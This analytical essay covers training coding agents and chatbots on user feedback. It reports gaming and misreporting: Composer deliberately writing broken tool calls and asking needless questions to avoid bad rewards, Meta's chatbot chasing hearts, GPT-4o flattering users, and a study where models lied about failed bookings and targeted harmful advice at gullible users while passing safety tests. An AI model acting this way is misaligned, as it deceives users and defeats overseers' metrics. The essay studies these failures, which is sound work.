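Advertisers have long faced the same problem. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 randomized experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online advertisements. Most of the experiments reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and Lewis and Rao could link advertisements to individual purchases.

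In the representative campaign, the firm spends $0.14 per person and keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by $0.35 per person. Sales average $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The general sample-size rule uses the variance of the outcome in place of p(1−p), so detecting a $0.35 increase takes 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group.

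That only shows that the advertisements had some effect on sales. A campaign that breaks even raises sales by $0.28. Distinguishing it from one that earns 25% means detecting a difference of $0.07, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group.

According to the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide in half of the actual experiments. Only 3 of the 25 could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

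The firms also could not have used ordinary sales records instead. In the representative campaign, the advertisements explain about five millionths of the variation in sales. An analysis of sales records would therefore go wrong if it missed any other cause that explained even that much, such as people seeing more advertisements when they are already shopping.

A company selling agents has some advantages over these advertisers, because subscription payments vary less than retail purchases and an agent that people use every day should affect them more than an advertisement does. But a company selling to businesses may have far fewer customers. With 2,000 annual contracts split between two agents and a renewal rate of 90%, the minimum detectable effect is 3.8 percentage points, so the new agent would have to prevent more than a third of cancellations before the company could expect to detect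 the improvement.

### How a careful test can still mislead

All these calculations assume that the company looks at one result once, at a time chosen in advance, but teams usually check a dashboard repeatedly. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of declaring a winner between two equal agents rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. A team that checks five times can keep the chance at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check.

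Tracking many metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company compares equally good agents on 20 independent metrics, each at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It can correct for this by dividing the threshold by 20, but each comparison then needs about 1.9 times as much data. It can avoid needing the extra data by choosing one main metric beforehand and treating the others as clues to investigate.

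When tests are small, false alarms make up a larger share of the apparent successes. Kohavi and colleagues cite estimates that only about 10% of the changes tested at companies such as Booking.com and Netflix were improvements. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes to its agent and 100 of them are real improvements. The table counts only the results that show a significant improvement.

| Power | Real improvements detected | False alarms | Share of apparent successes that are false |
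|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 20% | 20 | 22.5 | 53% |

Low power also exaggerates the improvements that the company detects, because only a lucky overestimate will pass the threshold. Kohavi and colleagues cite a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise sales conversions by 337%. The test had about 80 visitors per group, but detecting a 10% rise would have taken about 41,600 per group.

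Readers need the sample size or an uncertainty interval to notice such problems. Chen and colleagues publish both for their experiments. Cursor's published A/B results for Composer include neither, although the company has so many users that it may well have had enough data.

Some effects also fade or grow with time. Developers may rate a new agent highly in its first week because it is unfamiliar, or poorly because they haven't learned how to direct it. Adding users makes the first-week estimate more precise but doesn't show what happens in the tenth week. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) therefore treats the length of a test and the number of users as separate decisions.

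This is a problem for a company that can release a new checkpoint every five hours, because a two-week test would span 67 of them. Suppose each checkpoint raises the merge rate by 0.03 points. Confirming one such gain would take about 37 million pull requests per group, but confirming the combined gain of 2 points from all 67 would take only 8,400 per group. The company could therefore keep a random group of users on the old version and compare them with everyone else after two weeks. That would show whether the training process is working, though the company still could not determine which of the 67 updates had helped.

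## What happened when models were trained on signals from users?

Academic teams have trained on outcome signals only at a small scale. OpenClaw-RL learned from simulated users, and the OpenHands researchers fine-tuned a model on a few thousand segments. Companies with millions of users can train on far more signals, and Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have described the results of doing so. Each reported on its own product, and only Meta published enough numbers for outsiders to check the size of the effect.

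### Cursor Tab

Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting edits, runs after every keystroke or cursor movement and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. They quickly accept or reject nearly every one, which makes this one of the easiest cases of learning from users.

The hard part is knowing when to suggest nothing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code alone. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot handled this in 2022 with a separate small model, which scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold weak suggestions, with a reward along these lines:

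| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The programmer rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only if p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. To set a different threshold t, a trainer would give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

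Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Without a term for size, Tab could get more reward by splitting a ten-line suggestion into ten one-line suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was almost entirely that Tab interrupted people less with suggestions they didn't want. For example, if they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790, accept 303 and reject 487 instead of 700.

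### The same result with a different reward

*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub trained a rival product that also predicts the next edit. The first model, trained on pull requests, tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a general model with no special training. Pull requests show the finished change, but not the order of the edits or the moments when no edit should be made. GitHub then recorded staff volunteers as they edited code, and later added reinforcement learning with a large language model as the grader.

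GitHub didn't include users' reactions in the reward and used them only to decide which models to release, by testing candidates on a small share of real requests. It tried nearly thirty candidates over one summer, and none was good enough to replace the existing model. The table compares GitHub's three releases with Cursor's. The last column is the product of the first two changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted in total |
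|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The May and November releases look much like Cursor's. The products started from different points, so the comparison isn't fair, but the similarity means Tab's numbers are no evidence that rewards from users work better than rewards from a good grader. The main advantage of Cursor's method may be that nobody has to write and update the grading criteria.

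*The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally optimized the model that completes code at the cursor for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. Its newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

This is weaker evidence about training on retained text than it may seem. GitHub describes using retained characters to compare models in live tests, while the training reward covered the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code. The new model also had 35% less delay, and people may accept more suggestions simply because they arrive in time. The model could also exploit the reward. An early version wrote long completions padded with comments until GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

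Other reports on code completion add less evidence. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, claims that learning from how programmers use their editors helped a model at Augment, a company that sells coding tools, as much as doubling its size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduces Cursor's method with open software, but the team didn't have enough users, so they used a language model as a judge to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the small model may only have learned to make suggestions that the judge scores highly.

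### Cursor Composer

Composer is a better test for agents, because it takes many actions before the user reacts. Cursor trains it in a loop:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for anything that got worse.
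5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of an A/B test on Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, confidence intervals, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. If the reported changes are relative and 60% of edits persisted before, the gain in persistence is about 1.4 percentage points. By Kohavi and colleagues' rule, detecting that takes about 20,000 edits in each group. If 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is about 0.3 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 147,000 follow-ups in each group. Cursor has enough users that chance is unlikely to explain these changes.

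The quicker replies may account for part of the drop in complaints, since people are less irritable when they wait less. The persistence figure has a different weakness, related to how Composer learned to avoid bad scores.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the system can't run. Cursor originally discarded those examples from training. Composer then learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

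Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the habit formed, but discarding the broken calls probably caused it indirectly. The probabilities of all the agent's possible actions have to add up to 100%. Suppose that on a hard task the agent makes a real attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most of the real attempts fail, so training makes them less probable. Some of that lost probability goes to the broken call, even though no update ever rewarded it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

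Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for bad code if it wrote none. Asking is often right, but Composer's reward never made asking score worse than editing. Tab's reward also gives 0 for holding back, but Tab gives up expected reward whenever it withholds a suggestion with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor hasn't published the exact fault in Composer's reward, but a reward of −1 for a rejected edit and 0 for everything else would have the same effect, because an edit could never score higher than a question.

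Cursor was monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward to stabilize the share. Without that change, the share would have collapsed.

A milder version of this habit would improve the published results without improving the agent. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 70 are easy and users keep 80% of the edits, while 30 are risky and users keep 40%. Overall, users keep 68% of the edits. If the agent asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky cases, users keep 62 of its 85 edits, or 73%. That is a relative rise of about 7%, three times what Cursor reported, even though none of the edits are better. The A/B results would be more convincing if they included how often each version made an edit.

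Cursor's later announcements don't show how much training on users' reactions can improve a model. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits that model's improvement to harder training environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and short hints that Cursor inserts at the point where a run went wrong. It gives no results from users' reactions. Cursor still uses those reactions to choose between versions of the software around the model. In these tests, it measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals.

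### Meta's heart reactions

Meta ran the best-documented trial, on a chatbot rather than an agent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies as a training signal. Users add a heart by pressing and holding a reply, and only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is a correlation between users, so it doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same user would make them stay.

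The team trained a small model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Each reply came from a different conversation, so the model never saw two replies to the same message with a label showing which was better. This made little difference in a side experiment on public data, where training on separately labelled replies lowered accuracy by about 3% compared with training on pairs.

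Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, but the team hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts. The researchers also found that the predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down replies that rightly refused a request.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million messages.

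| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase has a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase has an interval from about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because Meta assigned users to versions at random but calculated the interval as if every message were independent. If similarity between messages from the same user raises the variance by 17% or more, the 9.7% increase is no longer statistically significant.

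The most heavily trained version got fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score came from a separate model trained on annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure what users thought, but the drop is still large for such a small gain in hearts.

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship. The trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye, and repeated this after each further message. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data.

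But the goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the general change in tone. It is hard to say whether that counts as reward hacking. Users may prefer a warmer chatbot, or they may be responding to warmth in place of a useful answer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured hearts and not whether people came back.

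To address this, Meta tried several weights and avoided the highest. Han and colleagues suggest it would be better to count hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. With a simple weighted sum, a useless reply can still score well if it is charming.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

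In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used its memory of past chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

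The thumbs data is therefore one of several possible causes of the flattery. OpenAI called its assessment early and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

We can learn more from it about testing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy and its researchers had discussed the risk. The model did well on the general tests and in the A/B test, which measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter more, and a test that counts the clicks will show an improvement, however many users it includes.

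The one warning came from some of the expert testers, who felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will:

- treat problems of behavior, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good
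- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes offer a new model first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if users tire of flattery, but it would make feedback slower and harder to trace to a particular reply.

### An experiment with gullible users

Company accounts can't isolate the effect of feedback, because several things change at once. Before the Meta and OpenAI cases, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated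 the process with the updated model.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket, where the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing that all is well | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
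| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The booking assistant is the most similar to a coding agent, because the user sees the agent's report but not the tool's output. The model got bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it stopped admitting it.

Most people probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit, so the team repeated the personal-problem setting with two kinds of user, only one of which was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result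 also held when the background information didn't include this description.

The small share of gameable users offers little protection because the model can treat people differently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. A reply that wins over those 20 would lose the approval of the other 980 if everyone received it, but a model that can recognize the 20 can give that reply only to them, without losing anyone else's approval.

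This also makes the behavior hard to find. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior. Someone reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. They also used a stronger model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

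The main limitation is that language models played the users. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show more harm. The researchers reply that it only takes a small minority of real users who are vulnerable in these ways. I find that persuasive about the incentive, but less so about how quickly a company's model would learn to act on it.

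The simulator could rate any conversation, whereas Meta's users leave a heart on one reply in a thousand. If 2% of users are gameable and they react as rarely as everyone else, they would leave only about 20 of the hearts on a million replies. A product with hundreds of millions of users would still collect thousands of hearts from gameable users, but these would be a weak signal among many others.

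The effects seen with real people have so far been milder. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluations taught models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. In the later cases at Meta and OpenAI, models trained partly on users' approval became more ingratiating. Neither company's account covers whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, and average scores would not have shown such a difference.

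### Do real users limit cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can have a gap. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a training environment, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and complain when it doesn't work, so each attempt at cheating becomes a bug report.

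Real work does rule out some shortcuts that agents find in benchmarks and synthetic tasks. Agents have passed coding benchmarks by looking up the published fix or finding the hidden tests, which wouldn't help them repair a customer's invoices. Composer 2.5 solved one synthetic task by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, which was possible only because someone had deleted the function to create the task. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that models sometimes recognize a fake environment and try out tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the environment a model is trained in and the one where it is used.

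Cursor's two examples don't support the argument very well, though. Users who got a broken tool call or a needless question may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect it. Cursor found the questions by watching the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is true, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture what users want.

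It depends largely on what the user can see, and when.

| How the user experiences the fault | Example | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Notices it immediately | The invoice program crashes | Falls |
| Notices it weeks later | The monthly report is wrong | Rises, because the user had already approved the fix |
| Never sees it | The agent says it ran tests that it skipped | Rises |
| Enjoys it | The agent praises a poor design | Rises |

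When agents are scored on user satisfaction, falsely claiming success scores better on average than admitting failure whenever users are less likely to catch the lie than to be dissatisfied with the truth. For example, if a satisfied reply scores +1, a dissatisfied one scores −1, and 70% of users are dissatisfied when the agent admits that it couldn't fix a bug, the admission scores −0.4 on average. A false claim of success scores −1 if the user notices before replying and +1 if not, so it scores better than the admission unless users notice at least 70% of the time.

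A trainer who can tell a discovered lie from an ordinary complaint could score the lie −5. Users would then need to notice only about 23% of false claims for honesty to score better than lying. But if users notice none of them, no penalty is large enough, and the trainer has to compare the agent's claims with the tool results instead. In the booking setting, a program could do that by checking whether the tool had returned an error.

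To account for delayed faults, a company can hold back some of the reward until the month-end report has run. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) raises the version of this problem that is hardest to catch, in which reviewers accept each change but the project's overall quality declines over months, so no single reaction would show the decline.

Cursor's argument is weakest for faults that users like, because users' approval trains the agent to commit them. Yet OpenAI's case also gives the argument some support. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. Some users therefore helped expose the flattery, even though users' clicks had probably encouraged it. People can notice a pattern across many replies, even if they would have rated each one well, and they can describe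 it in a written complaint but not with a thumbs-up button. A company benefits only if somebody reads the complaints and can overrule the score.

Even when users expose cheating, it affects them first. Cheating in a training environment wastes computing time, but when Composer wrote a broken tool call to avoid a bad score, a user was waiting for it to do the work.

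## Which occupations and tasks give fast, clear outcomes?

Cursor can train Tab on real reactions because programmers accept or reject each suggestion almost immediately. A company whose agent drafts contracts gets no comparably fast feedback. Psychologists have studied a similar difference among human professions to learn when experience makes people better at their work and when it only makes them more confident.

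### When experience teaches people

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes kind environments as those where people get accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones as those where the feedback is missing or biased. Weather forecasting is kind because forecasters soon find out whether it rained. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment involves an early 20th-century doctor who often predicted which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

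*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting professional intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though Klein had spent his career studying the successes of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had spent his studying errors.

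They cite a review by James Shanteau whose findings fit these conditions. It found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of the job and bad at others. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks give clear outcomes than which occupations do.

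Software can learn from far more cases than a person can. Kahneman and Klein describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas do better in noisy environments because statistics can pick out weak cues and a formula applies them the same way every time. An agent might therefore learn from outcomes that are too noisy for a person to learn from.

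But more cases don't help when the feedback is misleading. If a sales agent stops writing to customers it considers unpromising, it helps make its own prediction come true, as the typhoid doctor did. Those customers will rarely buy, whether or not the agent was right about them.

### Five criteria and nine kinds of work

For an agent's tasks, these conditions suggest five questions:

- How soon does the outcome arrive?
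- Does a computer record it in a form that someone can link to the agent's work?
- How many other causes affect it?
- How often does the same kind of task recur?
- How much harm does a failure do?

Frequent repetition can make up for noise. Suppose 2% of sales emails get a reply and a better agent would raise that to 2.2%. By Kohavi and colleagues' rule, detecting the improvement takes 78,400 emails in each group. An agent that sends 10,000 a day for its customers would send enough for both groups in 16 days. Companies reorganize their departments too rarely to produce a sample that large.

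The harm a failure can cause matters because an agent learns by comparing successes with failures, and in real use each failure affects someone. A company can let an agent try 1,000 email subject lines, but it can't let one experiment that way on patients with chest pain.

In the table, an asterisk marks entries based on measurements or vendors' published rules. The other entries are judgements, and tasks within a row can differ a lot.

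| Work | Wait for an outcome | Recorded digitally? | Other causes | Recurrence | Harm from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | Minutes for tests, typically under 1 to 13 hours for a merge decision* | Yes | Few for tests, more for merges | Constant | Usually low, since people can undo a change |
| Customer support | 1 to 3 days of silence* | Yes, but in several systems | Some, such as the customer's patience | Constant | Low to moderate |
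| Sales outreach | Days for a reply, months for a sale | Yes | Many, such as price and budgets | Constant | Low |
| Advertising copy | Minutes for clicks, weeks for sales | Clicks yes, purchases partly | Almost everything else that affects sales* | Frequent | Low |
| Bookkeeping | Up to a month for a bank reconciliation, a year or more for an audit | Yes | Few | Constant | Moderate, and correctable until someone files the accounts |
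| Contract drafting | Weeks for a signature, years for a dispute | Signatures yes, disputes rarely | Many | Frequent, but deals differ | High and slow to appear |
| Medical advice | Days to years | Partly, across many providers | Many, since patients often recover anyway or ignore the advice | Constant for common complaints | Very high |
| Scientific research | Hours for a calculation, years for a discovery to hold up | Partly | Many | Rarely the same twice | Mostly wasted time |
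| Management | Months to years | Hardly | Very many | Rare | High |

Bookkeeping seems to be a good source of outcome signals because the bank statement is a separate record that the agent can't alter. If the books and the statement differ by $40, something needs explaining. But the totals still match when the agent puts an expense in the wrong category, and that error may not be found until the audit.

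In contract negotiation, a quick outcome can be a worse training signal than none. The other side signs within weeks, but people sign most readily when the terms favor them. An agent trained on signatures would learn to make concessions, and its client might discover this only in a dispute years later.

### What "resolved" means in customer support

Customer support does well on most of the criteria. Some vendors charge by the outcome, so they have had to define success precisely. Intercom's agent, Fin, costs 99 cents per resolution, according to Stripe, which handles the billing. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists four ways a conversation can end.

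| Recorded state | What happened | Does the business pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolved | The customer replied positively to Fin's last answer | Yes |
| Assumed resolved | The customer left without asking for a person or giving negative feedback | Yes |
| Escalated | Fin handed the conversation to an employee | No, except for handoffs that are part of a set procedure |
| Abandoned | The customer left before Fin gave an answer | No |

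If a customer reads a useless answer and gives up, the conversation counts as resolved, because "abandoned" covers only people who leave before getting any answer. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In bosbeest's thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company corrected its earlier statement and explained that it still bills for a resolution when an employee has replied after Fin, as long as the customer didn't ask for more help.

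These rules may be reasonable for billing, but they would make a bad reward. Under Fin's billing terms, a conversation in which the customer doesn't respond counts as abandoned if the agent asked a clarifying question, but as resolved if the agent guessed an answer. Suppose a customer's request is vague and a guess is right half the time. Half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave silently, and the rest ask for a person. Suppose also that when the agent asks a clarifying question first, 30% of customers never reply, but it gives the right answer to 90% of those who do.

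| What the agent does | Problems solved | Counted as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses immediately | 50% | 75% |
| Asks a question first | 63% | 66.5% |

An agent trained on the billing definition would learn to guess instead of asking questions. Composer, by contrast, learned to ask needless questions because its reward was tied to its edits.

Zendesk, a competitor, charges for a resolution only if the customer goes silent and a language model judges that the agent solved the problem. Under the tiers Zendesk introduced on May 18, 2026, the model reads the conversation 72 hours after the last message. Zendesk records a "verified resolution" if the model judges the problem solved and a "contained resolution" if not. Contained resolutions don't use up any of the customer's paid allowance. Under an earlier Zendesk definition, the model had to confirm that the response was relevant, so a wrong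 answer could pass that check.

Vendors also wait different lengths of time before counting a resolution. SparrowDesk (2026) counts one after 24 hours of silence from the customer. If a customer tries the suggested fix two days later and writes back, SparrowDesk will already have counted a success, but Zendesk will not. Equally good agents can therefore have different resolution rates, so the rates are not comparable across vendors.

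Tracking repeat contacts catches some of the failures that are missed when a customer's silence counts as success. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and 800 initially count as resolved, but 100 of those 800 customers still have their problem. Forty return to the same conversation, 35 email or phone instead, and 25 never come back. Under Intercom's rule, the resolution rate is 76%. Matching email and phone records would lower it to 72.5%. The true rate is 70%, but contact records can't show this because the last 25 customers never made contact again.

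Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often customers return through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026), who was thinking of selling an auditing tool, asked other Intercom users whether the share was nearer 2% or 20%. Nobody had a figure from matched records. One participant, whose team has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited some of Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling. That is reassuring, but the check was informal, and the same participant mentioned customers who gave up on Fin and then contacted the team through another channel. The participant mostly blamed those customers for not following good advice, but a trainer would have to decide whether advice that people don't follow is good.

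Another participant said to export the resolved conversations, match customers by email address or phone number, and flag anyone who made contact elsewhere within 72 hours or 7 days. Someone then has to read a sample of the flagged cases, because some of these customers have a new problem. A company could also send a random share of requests to employees and compare what percentage of customers come back from each group, since new problems should be about equally common in both.

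For some support tasks, the company's records give a much better outcome signal than anything in the conversation. If Fin tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer may leave happy even if the refund didn't go through, and a language model reading the transcript would miss the failure too. The payment system shows whether the refund was made. Cancellations and address changes can also be checked against records, but advice on how to use a product usually can't.

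### Scores for whole occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored every American occupation by how easily someone could build a reinforcement-learning environment for its tasks. They took 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score each one:

1. If the task needs a physical body, it scores zero. This removed 43.9% of the tasks.
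2. Otherwise, the model gives it 1 to 10 on eight properties: how verifiable the result is, how easy the setting is to simulate, how much of the relevant information is visible, how much the task varies, how many decisions depend on one another, how quick and specific the feedback is, whether software can do the task without a graphical interface, and whether it leaves a product that someone can grade.
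3. The average becomes an index from 0 to 100: (average − 1) ÷ 9 × 100.
4. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Tax preparers scored 71. Among broad occupational groups, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office and administrative work 53, business and finance 50, and construction 8. Executives scored lowest of all seniority levels. Tasks that don't require physical work scored lower on variety and verifiability than on any other property.

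The ranking mostly agrees with the table of nine kinds of work, but the method has a weakness. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulation a prerequisite and argue that a task is no use if it can be verified but not simulated, or simulated but not verified. Yet their index averages the scores, so high scores can make up for a low one. A task with the lowest possible score for verifiability and 8 for everything else would get an index of 68, just below data warehousing specialists at 70. Multiplying the scores, or using the lowest one, would fit their argument better.

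Some scores also look odd. Marriage therapists and mental health counselors score slightly above the median occupation, even though Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy as an example of work whose results experts dispute. The median is low because so many occupations are largely physical, so an office occupation can score above it and still score low compared with other office work.

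Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model, but the models could share mistakes. The index also has a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Most of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both measures. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation is −0.10. This leaves the index without independent support for the tasks where it matters most, though it doesn't refute the index, because the two studies asked different questions. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that they haven't tested the index against actual automation.

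Data on where people use agents is only loosely comparable to the index. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, software engineering made up nearly 50% of tool calls on the company's API in early 2026. The index ranks software work highly but puts office work only three points behind, so ease of training can't explain why people use agents so much more for software. Programmers build the agents and try them first, and a single bug fix can take dozens of tool calls, which inflates software's share.

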